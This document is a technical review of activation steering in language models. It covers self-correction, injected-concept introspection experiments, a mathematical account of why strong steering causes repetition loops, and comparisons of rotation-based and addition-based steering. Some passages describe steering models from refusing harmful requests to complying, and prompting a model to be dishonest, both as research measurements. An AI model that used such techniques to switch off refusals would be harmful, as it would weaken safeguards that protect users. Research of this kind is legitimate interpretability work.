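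Some internal features seem to contribute to recovery. Switching off 26 features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic replies reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce it. About half of the 26 were no more active on off-topic replies than on matching ones, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text. An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. The recovery rate rose to 14.8% when the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic.

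Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated steering strength, where the text had gone off-topic but was still coherent enough for the model to correct. Stronger steering produced repetition instead.

The gap between Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller models may not be due to size alone, because McKenzie and colleagues also steered the large model at an earlier point, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the others. They chose the earlier layer partly because it showed the behaviour more clearly, and they suspect that steering there left the model more layers in which to correct the disturbance.

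*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a different kind of resistance in the Gemma 3 family. Models had to say what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while being steered with the difference between "owl" and "hawk". Smaller models could be steered into answering "owl", but larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The post suggests that larger models may recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make a fact hard to override with one vector. The experiment used only a few questions and a simple method. If the result holds up, larger models might be harder to steer away from a fact but no harder to make incoherent.

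### Asking a model whether someone is steering it

A model that corrects itself after several sentences about body positions could have noticed the problem by reading those sentences. Lindsey tried to rule this out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025). He told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. On some trials, he added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations. To make each vector, he recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about the word and subtracted the average activations for other words.

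A coherent reply counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the concept correctly. Lindsey excludes cases where a model recognises its obsession after a few sentences, because anyone reading the text could do the same.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models he tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without injection. The vectors also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which counts against the idea that they simply encouraged agreement. Random vectors had to be about as long as a concept vector at strength 8 to work, and even then the model reported something in only 9 of 100 trials.

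The model reported injected concepts best at strengths of 2 and 4, and usually failed to report weaker injections. At higher strengths it showed what Lindsey calls "brain damage" and became consumed by the concept. When injected with "dust", it described a faint speck of dust as though it could see one. When injected with "vegetables", it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled. Fixation in this experiment therefore began at about the strength where the model stopped being able to report the injection, which is a good reason not to rely on a fixated model's reports about its own state.

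Some failures resembled the Golden Gate transcript. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, the model began to deny detecting anything, used the word by accident, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Lindsey doesn't count that as a success, and it looks much like the restarts McKenzie and colleagues studied.

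*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) later ran tens of thousands of injection trials on two open models, a Qwen and a Llama, and coherence again fell in both as strength increased.

A model can deny that a concept was injected even when its activations contain signs of the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Golden Gate Claude's claim that it had no obsession therefore isn't good evidence about what its activations contained.

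Training can make such reports far more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa used light fine-tuning to teach models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false positives. The models also named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training. The paper also describes a rival explanation that Lederman and Mahowald investigated, in which steering may cause the model to assign low probability to ordinary input text and then report that something is wrong. A model could detect steering this way without representing the injected vector as one of its own thoughts.

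## Why strong steering produces repetition loops

When steering is strong enough, models often fall into repetition loops. One explanation is that the steering vector overwhelms the influence of the prompt, so the next-token probabilities are nearly the same at every step. Another is that each time a token appears in the text, the model becomes more likely to write it again. Both could contribute to the same loop, but the first would mean that the loop shows which tokens the vector makes more likely, while the second would mean that it mostly shows how the model copies from its own output.

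### A simplified model of steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed drowning out mathematically, starting with a model much simpler than a transformer. This model gives each context (the text so far) its own vector h, and multiplies h by a matrix W to get a logit for every token. Each token belongs to exactly one concept. In their example, the vocabulary is nine letters and the concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek. A context contains letters of only one concept, and every token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. They also assume the model is trained perfectly, so its unsteered probabilities match those in the data.

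The steering vector v is a difference of means between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. Because logits are a linear function of h, adding αv to h adds α times a fixed number to each token's logit. That number is the token's log-odds:

M(z) = average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept − average log-probability of z in contexts without it

A token that is equally likely in both kinds of context has M = 0. One that is about 20 times likelier when the concept is present has M = 3, since *e*³ is about 20. Softmax raises *e* to each logit, which gives:

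steered probability of z ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

Here p(z) is the token's unsteered probability after the current prompt, and ∝ leaves out the division by the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prompt affects the result only through p(z), which stays fixed while the exponential grows. With enough steering, differences in M therefore outweigh any differences in p.

### "Bridge", "San" and "the"

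Suppose the model can write only three tokens, and the steered concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. Before steering, "bridge" has a probability of 0.01, "San" has 0.02 and "the" has 0.97. Their M values are 3, 2 and 0. At α = 1, the products are 0.01 × *e*³ = 0.20 for "bridge", 0.02 × *e*² = 0.15 for "San" and 0.97 × *e*⁰ = 0.97 for "the". They total 1.32, so the probability of "bridge" rises from 0.01 to 0.20/1.32, or 0.15.

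| α | "bridge" | "San" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

"San" belongs to the concept, but its probability peaks at 0.19 near α = 1.8 and then declines. A token's probability grows only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so this average rises from 0.07 without steering to 2.3 at α = 2. "San" has an M of 2, so its probability falls once the average passes 2. "Bridge" has the highest M, so the average never exceeds it and its probability keeps rising.

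Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any vocabulary in their simplified model. As steering strength increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that the tokens with the highest log-odds keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The total probability of the target concept rises throughout along an S-shaped curve, even while the probabilities of most of its tokens are falling.

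This may explain why topic fixation comes before repetition. At moderate strengths, the probability is spread over several words about the bridge, allowing varied text on one subject, but at higher strengths nearly all of it is on one word.

The example also shows how a smooth change in probabilities can produce an abrupt change in text. Greedy decoding picks "the" in this context until α reaches about 1.5, and "bridge" above that. The switching point depends on the prompt. If "bridge" and "San" both started a hundred times less likely, as they might in a reply about tax, greedy decoding would switch to "bridge" at about α = 3.1. So the same steering strength can be harmless for some prompts and ruin the output for others, as happened with the Eiffel Tower feature.

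### What happens at extreme strength

A real transformer has further blocks after the steered layer, and it normalises the result before computing logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case. The activation that reaches the end of the network is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later blocks add. Each of those blocks reads a rescaled copy of the stream, so its output stays below a fixed size however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit. At large enough α, the sum points almost exactly along v, and the final normalisation removes its length. The logits then approach LN(v)Wᵀ, where LN is the normalisation and Wᵀ compares the result with each token's vector. For large negative α, they approach LN(−v)Wᵀ. Neither expression contains the prompt.

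Normalisation also makes a transformer's logits settle at finite values as steering gets stronger, so several tokens can keep a substantial share of the probability. In the simplified model, the logits grow without bound, so all the probability eventually goes to the tokens with the highest M.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil, medicine and sycophancy. They tracked the eight most probable tokens at α = 200. As α increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. Because the tokens were chosen for being probable at α = 200, the curves don't show how a typical token behaves, but they do show probability concentrating on fewer tokens.

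Cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also behaved as predicted. It rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, roughly in proportion to α² for small values. At extreme strengths it levelled off, as one would expect if the predictions had stopped depending on the text.

Many of the most probable words at α = 200 fit the concept. Steering towards joy favoured "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and steering towards medicine favoured "cardiovascular" and "clinical". The connection was looser for steering towards lying, which favoured "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual". At α = −200, none of the tracked tokens was related to the concept. The tokens that −v favours needn't mean the opposite of the concept, which may explain why Braun and colleagues got "and and and" when they steered a model strongly away from toxicity.

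Other results fit the theory less well. The dominant tokens had the most extreme log-odds only when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered at the final layer. At the middle layers, where most studies steer, the log-odds didn't generally predict which token would dominate, presumably because later blocks transform the vector's effect. Steering at early layers often favoured tokens unrelated to the concept.

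For some concepts and layers, there was a range of α in which the most probable token was "-" or "." and the output became degenerate. The concept appeared less often in this range, although in theory it should keep appearing more often as α increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the S-shaped prediction as "more often true than false". Some of the exceptions came from the judge model, which counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil until it received stricter instructions.

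Weaker steering produces a similar narrowing. When Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, the changes in log-probability were roughly normally distributed for most tokens, but the log-probabilities of a small group rose far more than that distribution would predict. They suggest raising the frequency penalty when words from the steering vector appear too often. These experiments don't show that narrowing causes loops, because they measured probabilities and the presence of concepts, not repetition.

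### Repetition that feeds on itself

Models can fall into loops without steering. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models, which are open research models, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into a repeating cycle 82% of the time. Pythia models aren't trained as chat assistants, so this rate may not apply to the models in most steering studies. Still, a loop in greedily decoded steered text is weak evidence that steering caused it unless the same prompt produces no loop without steering.

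Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. One repeated token was enough to start the effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a causal test in models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repeats in both models.

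*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) offers an explanation for how training could produce this habit, based on artificial training data in which one sequence in a thousand did nothing but loop. These sequences were too rare to change the model's behaviour noticeably at the start of a text, but once the model had looped, its probability of looping again climbed towards 1. When the training data contained no looping sequences, this probability stayed roughly constant.

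Each repeat makes another more likely, much as evidence accumulates in ordinary reasoning. Suppose one in every thousand texts loops, and each repeat is ten times as likely in a looping text as in a normal one. After three repeats, the odds that the text is looping are about even, and after five they are about 100 to 1. Predicting another repeat is then reasonable, even though the resulting answer is bad.

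Induction heads are the best-understood mechanism for this kind of copying. An attention head is a part of an attention block that gathers information from particular earlier positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how two of them cooperate, using a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later reaches the word "Michael" again:

1. An early head, working at "Jordan", copies in the information that the previous token was "Michael".
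2. At the second "Michael", a later head, the induction head, attends to the position marked as following "Michael". It finds "Jordan" there and raises that token's logit.

The same circuit can sustain a loop. In "bridge bridge bridge", another "bridge" follows each earlier one, so every repeat gives the induction head one more place to copy "bridge" from. The circuit works on any sequence of tokens, regardless of meaning.

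Evidence for induction heads is strongest in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which disabling these heads made attention-only models worse at learning from their context, and notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a study in which removing heads one after another reduced copying almost in proportion to the number removed, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it. Disabling a few heads may therefore not stop loops in a large model.

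Mahaut and Franzon found signs of more than one mechanism. They compared loops that arose after ordinary sentences with identical loops they planted by writing the repeated phrase twice in the prompt. In the planted loops, the model's confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. In the natural loops, its confidence was high from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. After about two repeats, however, two heads that also supported the planted loops abruptly became more active, so the mechanism that starts a loop may differ from the one that sustains it.

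A separate mechanism may explain loops of punctuation and line breaks. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fallback that appears early in training, in which attention collapses onto tokens with little content, such as newlines. This fallback can sustain a loop even when the prompt contains nothing to copy.

### Features and states linked to repetition

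If models have internal components for repetition, steering might activate them by accident. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched three models for such components. They first located the layers that contributed most to continuing inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" with another "Jack". They then steered with one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time from those layers, and called it a repetition feature if the resulting text scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words.

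The table shows average scores when the models answered questions that ask for lists. All steering used a coefficient of 2. The ordinary features were chosen at random, and there were as many of them as repetition features.

| Model and layer | No steering | Ordinary features raised | Repetition features raised | Repetition features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
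| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The high scores in the fourth column are partly guaranteed, because Yao, Yang and colleagues selected the features for producing repetition when steered. The last column is better evidence, because features selected this way would not necessarily reduce repetition when switched off. Switching them off greatly reduced repetition in lists but had almost no effect on ordinary questions, which produced less repetition to begin with.

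These results show that the direction of steering matters, since the same coefficient caused much more repetition with some features than with others. Many of the features that turned up repeatedly were associated with names, times and mathematics. A steering vector for an ordinary concept could therefore cause loops because it overlaps with a direction that promotes repetition. The results don't show how strong the steering was relative to the activations, because the coefficient alone doesn't measure that.

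Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, mapped repetition in models' whole internal states. In each of 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, they trained a classifier to tell repeating text from other text using feed-forward activity, and kept the 20 to 61 most useful units. Classifiers using these units were about 97–99% accurate on new text. When the researchers plotted the model's activity token by token, a typical repeating text moved from the region of ordinary writing into a separate repetition region and stayed there.

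Amplifying the activity that marks the region increased repetition in every model, so at least part of that activity causes repetition. A classifier's success alone would not show this, because the classifier could be detecting repetition that had already happened. At high strengths, the effect levelled off or slightly reversed in several models. A next experiment could steer with an ordinary concept, such as the Eiffel Tower, and check whether the resulting loops enter the same region. If they did, that would be good evidence that the model was in a general repetition state.

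### Testing the two explanations on steered text

The explanations make different predictions about decoding and about what happens if someone switches off the steering during a loop.

| Test | If the vector drowns out the prompt | If repetition feeds on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | One token repeats without end | Words, phrases or whole sentences repeat, sometimes without steering |
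| Sampling | A jumble of favoured tokens, with long runs only if one token has nearly all the probability | Fewer loops start, but established loops are hard to break |
| Vector removed mid-loop | The prompt regains its influence at once | The loop tends to continue |

In the mathematical limit, where steering completely drowns out the context, the probabilities are the same at every step, so greedy decoding must choose the same token every time. This can explain output such as "E E E E", but not a loop such as "I ponder on the nature of…", which needs different probabilities after "ponder" than after "nature". A model that produces such a loop must still be responding to its context.

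In the limit of strong steering, sampling draws each token independently from one fixed distribution. If "bridge" has a probability of 0.66, as in the example at α = 2, a run of it lasts about three tokens on average. At a probability of 0.90, it lasts ten tokens. With sampling, extreme steering should therefore often produce a list of related words instead of a loop, unless the vector strongly favours a single token.

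*Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that self-reinforcement is strong under greedy decoding and much weaker under random sampling. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences with a high initial probability reinforce themselves more, which helps to explain why greedy decoding, which favors probable text, is so prone to loops. But when Mahaut and Franzon sampled with a top-p below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, though often of a new phrase. The Eiffel Tower experiments don't show whether sampling helps, because they combined a lower temperature, which should encourage loops, with a repetition penalty, which discourages them.

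Loops appear at relative doses that are hard to reconcile with complete drowning out. Louapre's model was already writing repetitive gibberish about itself at a coefficient of 11, a relative dose of about 0.73. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, that dose supplies about 35% of the sum's squared length, and supplying 99% would take a dose of about 10. At the same coefficient, the model's answer about starting a business clearly mentioned the tower. If drowning out were complete, both prompts would have had the same next-token probabilities. The restarts that McKenzie and colleagues observed, in which a model returned to the user's question with the steering still on, also show that the prompt kept some influence.

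Partial drowning out remains plausible at these steering strengths, and it could combine with self-reinforcement. In the three-token example, α = 1 gives "bridge" a probability of only 0.15. Suppose, for illustration, that each appearance of "bridge" in the text doubles its weight relative to the other tokens. Its probability then rises to 0.26 after one appearance, 0.42 after two and 0.59 after three. Without steering, it would take seven appearances to pass one half. On this account, steering only has to make the word appear a few times before the model's tendency to copy earlier text is enough to keep it repeating.

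Steering could also start a loop by making other continuations less likely. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) suggests that steering suppresses high-probability continuations, so the model falls back on repetition. In Gemma 2 2B, repetition rose sharply beyond the strength the researchers had selected as effective, while the steering effect levelled off. A set of protective measures cut repetition to about a third, but one of them was a repetition penalty, so the improvement is weak evidence about the cause.

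Limiting which tokens receive the vector also helps. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* found that steering only early tokens reduced collapse in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while preserving the steering effect. Drowning out predicts this, because αv is no longer added to the later tokens' own activations, so the prompt can influence them normally. Self-reinforcement also predicts it if most loops start later in the text, where the vector no longer favours particular words.

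The result shows that the desired behaviour doesn't need constant steering. Once the opening is angry or flattering, the model can continue in that style from the text alone. So the useful effect of steering probably depends on the same sensitivity to earlier text that keeps a repetition loop going.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports results for a related method that steers only a chosen share of tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered away from toxicity, the share of repeated three-word sequences was 0.12 with every token steered, 0.06 with half, 0.03 with a fifth and 0.01 with none. Steering fewer tokens also reduces the total amount of steering, so these results don't distinguish between the explanations either.

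A researcher could test whether a loop depends on continued steering by letting a steered model start looping, copying its text into a fresh run without steering, and checking whether the loop continues. The run needs to be fresh because software normally stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and those would still contain the effects of steering.

Mahaut and Franzon's planted loops come close to this experiment. When they wrote a phrase twice in the prompt, unsteered models of all three sizes continued the loop every time under greedy decoding. They took each phrase from a loop that the same model had produced on its own, so the model was especially likely to repeat it. A steered loop may contain words that are very improbable under the unsteered model, and improbable sentences reinforce themselves less. Loops of fluent sentences would therefore probably continue after the vector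 is removed more often than a string such as "Tower iron Tower iron".

### What a loop reveals

A model's repetition and its choice of which word to repeat may have different causes. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, found that the two can occur separately in unsteered models. He started each of 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens and had it repeatedly choose the most probable next token given only the last two. The Pythia models and the larger GPT-Neo models, which had the same training data, most often arrived at the newline token. Pythia then wrote newlines indefinitely, while GPT-Neo almost always went on to other tokens. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, newline was the most common destination, at 59% of runs, but under 4% of all runs settled on a token that repeated itself.

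Two-token contexts are much shorter than a chat, and the effect largely disappeared in most models as the context grew. The distinction is still useful for steering, because the vector may determine what the text moves toward while the model's existing tendencies determine whether it stays there.

Computing LN(v)Wᵀ shows which tokens a vector v favours, without generating any text. If the top tokens include the one the model repeats, the vector itself probably explains the choice of word. The "E E E E" of the Eiffel Tower model could be such a case, since models often split names into several tokens, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues found fragments such as "happ" among the favoured tokens for joy. If the repeated token is not among the top tokens, the cause is more likely to be later layers or the model's general tendencies. The same is true of a loop of commas or newlines that appears with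 many unrelated vectors.

*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identified a direction linked to repetition in models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing token by token. Moderate steering against that direction reduced repetition, but very strong steering brought it back. These models work differently from the chatbots in most steering studies. Even so, the loops couldn't have been an expression of the target concept, because the researchers were steering towards the absence of repetition.

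Loops are even weaker evidence of whether the model represents a concept as a straight line or a curve. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues is linear throughout, so it has no curved region for an activation to leave, yet strong steering still concentrates its output on one or a few tokens. Repetition is therefore compatible with a fully linear representation.

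## Direction and length: the two changes made by adding a vector

Adding a vector turns an activation towards the concept and also changes the activation's length. One coefficient controls both, so when text degrades at high strength, either change could be responsible. Some researchers suspect the change in length and have built methods that turn activations while keeping their length fixed. At high strength, such methods sometimes do more damage than plain addition.

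### One addition, two effects

The angular score measures how far an activation h points towards a concept:

c = ⟨h/‖h‖, s⟩

Here s is the steering direction, scaled to length 1. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Dividing h by its length leaves only its direction. The score is 1 if h points the same way as s, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

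If an activation of length 15 is at right angles to s, adding a vector of length 8 along s gives a right-angled triangle whose hypotenuse is the new activation. Its length is 17, and c is 8/17, or about 0.47.

| Amount added | c | Angle turned | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.47 | 28° | 17.0 |
| 11 | 0.59 | 36° | 18.6 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 59° | 29.2 |

The first two rows match Louapre's Eiffel Tower trials, in which the model's description of itself was readable at strength 8 and gibberish at strength 11. If the model's activations started at right angles to the feature, the steered activations at these two strengths differed by only 8 degrees in direction and 9% in length. At much higher strengths, the turn approaches its limit of 90 degrees, while the length keeps growing.

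The same addition turns different tokens by different amounts. Adding 8 to an activation of length 30 at right angles to s gives a c of only 0.26. If the activation has length 15 but starts at c = −0.3, adding 8 brings it to 0.24 and leaves it slightly shorter than before, because part of the addition cancels what was there. Starting from +0.3, the same addition gives 0.66. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, derive the amount α that a token needs to reach a target score γ:

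α = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For a target of 0.47, these three tokens need about 16, 12 and 3.

The lengths of real activations vary enough for this to matter. Three-quarters of the way through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the standard deviation of the length was 12.5% of the mean for generated tokens and 140% for prompt tokens. The prompt figure is high largely because the first token's activation is far longer than the rest. A study that includes that token in its average length will understate the relative dose that the other tokens receive.

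### Where the concept is

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether concepts are encoded in the direction or the length of activations in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; SST-2 and IMDB, which contain positive and negative film reviews; and CivilComments, which contains toxic and non-toxic online comments. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear classifiers, one on the raw activations, one on activations rescaled to length 1, and one on the length alone.

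Rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 cases. On SST-2, for example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% with raw activations and 92.4% with rescaled ones. Using length alone gave an accuracy between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. This held even for Gemma, whose activations vary much more in length than those of the other models.

The direction of the activation encodes these concepts. They are all simple contrasts, such as true versus false, and other concepts might be encoded differently. The result also doesn't show whether length matters for fluency, because a classifier that detects sentiment doesn't test what else the model needs in order to write fluently.

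### The case for rotation

If length carries no information about the concept, changing it looks like only a side effect of steering. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, add that normalisation discards length before each block, and that a given angle, unlike a given α, means the same thing at any layer.

Their method picks a plane containing the direction for refusal and rotates only the part of the activation that lies in that plane. As they moved the target angle around the circle in 10-degree steps, models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. Scores on shortened versions of standard benchmarks mostly stayed steady around the full circle, although Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy between 160 and 280 degrees.

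Those results come from an adaptive version that rotates only activations already pointing partly towards refusal. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text across a wide range of rotation angles. Llama 3.2 3B produced stray refusals in various languages. Rotation preserves an activation's length, so excess length can't explain the incoherence. Vu and Nguyen attribute it to interference between several features that share the plane of rotation.

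The larger models may have stayed stable more because the edit was small than because the length stayed constant. Suppose an activation has length 15 and the part in the plane has length 3. Rotating that part by 180 degrees turns the whole activation by only 23 degrees, which is less than adding 8 did in the example above, though the method repeats the edit before every block.

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) instead rotates the whole activation by a fraction of the angle between it and a direction for truthful answers. A gate skips activations that already lean toward that direction. On TruthfulQA, rotation raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 34% to 50%, while contrastive addition raised it to 36%. The model's score for free-form answers, which combines truth and informativeness, rose from 48 to 55 with rotation and to 50 with addition. For Qwen2.5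 7B Instruct, rotation raised the free-form score from 74 to 78, while addition lowered it to 68.

Part of this advantage comes from the gate, which contrastive addition lacks. The Qwen model's free-form score stayed stable up to the maximum rotation strength of 1 with the gate, but fell sharply above 0.6 without it. Even without the gate, though, rotation gave 8–10% higher multiple-choice accuracy than addition when You and colleagues compared them at settings that reduced the variety of the model's activations equally. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) similarly reports that rotation defended better against harmful prompts than a matched addition.

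Strong rotation still makes answers much less informative, even though every activation keeps its original length. In a sweep on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a gate that let more rotation through, the share of truthful answers rose from 38% without steering to 97% at full strength, but the share of informative answers fell from 96% to 12%. Most of that drop came between strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, where the share fell from 92% to 25%. The uninformative answers weren't necessarily incoherent, since an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative.

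### Six methods at matched angles

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects by comparing six methods on their seven models. Each method used the same steering direction at the same layer, three-quarters of the way through the model, and was applied at every token.

| Method | Same c on every token? | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | No | Changes |
| Fixed addition, then original length restored | No | Kept |
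| Addition adjusted to each token | Yes | Changes |
| Rotation to a target c | Yes | Kept |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | No | Kept |
| Rotation to a target c, then rescaling | Yes | Multiplied by a chosen factor |

For methods that don't set c on each token, they adjusted the strength until the average c matched the target.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured damage mainly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. They used 200 Wikipedia passages and divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's. A ratio of 2 means that steering halved the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual tokens. Because the text is fixed, the ratio doesn't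 show whether the steered model's own writing would repeat itself or degrade in some other way.

Restoring the original length after a fixed addition made very little difference to the damage, though it should have reduced it if excess length were the cause. A second test compares rotation to a target c with addition adjusted to reach the same c. Both methods turn a given activation to the same direction, so their results differ only in length. At high targets, rotation had much higher perplexity than adjusted addition and lost more accuracy on MMLU.

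The last method varies length directly. The table compares rotation that keeps the original length with rotation followed by multiplying the length by 1.2. "Behaviour" is the average change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points.

| Target c | Perplexity ratio, length kept | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 | Behaviour, length kept | Behaviour, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
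| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, enlargement by a factor of 1.2 cut perplexity about 1.8-fold and barely changed the behaviour. Of the four factors tested (0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2), 1.2 was the best in all 70 comparisons at that target, and the best factor may be larger still. The model was still badly impaired, with perplexity 84 times the unsteered level, and the behaviour had already peaked at lower targets. The change in direction causes most of the damage, and the change in length makes it somewhat better or worse.

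These results aren't fully consistent. Length made a large difference when every token had the same c, but almost none when a fixed addition left c uneven. How the turn is spread over tokens clearly matters too. Rotation by a fixed angle had far higher perplexity than fixed addition with its length restored, although both keep length and had the same average c. The first token's unusually long vector might be part of the reason, since a fixed addition barely turns it, while rotation by a fixed angle turns it as far as any other token's.

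A separate comparison also gives mixed results for rotation. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) steered four models away from toxicity. Their method, COBRAS, keeps length constant but chooses a new direction for each activation and weakens the push if the activation is already on the desired side. Each cell gives perplexity, then toxicity.

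| Model | No steering | Contrastive addition | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 15.4 / 0.26 | 75.6 / 0.08 | 21.5 / 0.15 | 15.3 / 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.5 / 0.21 | 18.9 / 0.17 | 21.3 / 0.10 | 20.6 / 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6 / 0.22 | 19.6 / 0.15 | 23.0 / 0.12 | 20.1 / 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 / 0.19 | 28.2 / 0.12 | 68.5 / 0.13 | 23.8 / 0.11 |

Spherical Steering had higher perplexity than addition on three of the four models. On Mistral and Llama it also removed more toxicity, so it may have been steering more strongly. On Qwen it removed slightly less toxicity, and it more than doubled the perplexity. COBRAS had lower perplexity and toxicity than Spherical Steering on every model. Both methods keep length constant, so the difference must come from where and how far they turn each activation.

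### Aiming for a target projection

Another group of methods lets the length change and controls each activation's projection onto s, which is ‖h‖ multiplied by c. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest replies, and steered only the tokens on the dishonest side of its boundary. One of their methods moves the projection to a fixed target on the honest side, much like clamping. The other mirrors the projection across the boundary, so a token close to the boundary hardly moves.

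They gave Llama 3.3 70B a malicious system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
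| Fixed target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirroring | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

In the honesty test, neither selective method produced more coherent text than fixed addition. The comparison could show little difference, because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept coherence above 90% of its level with the good prompt.

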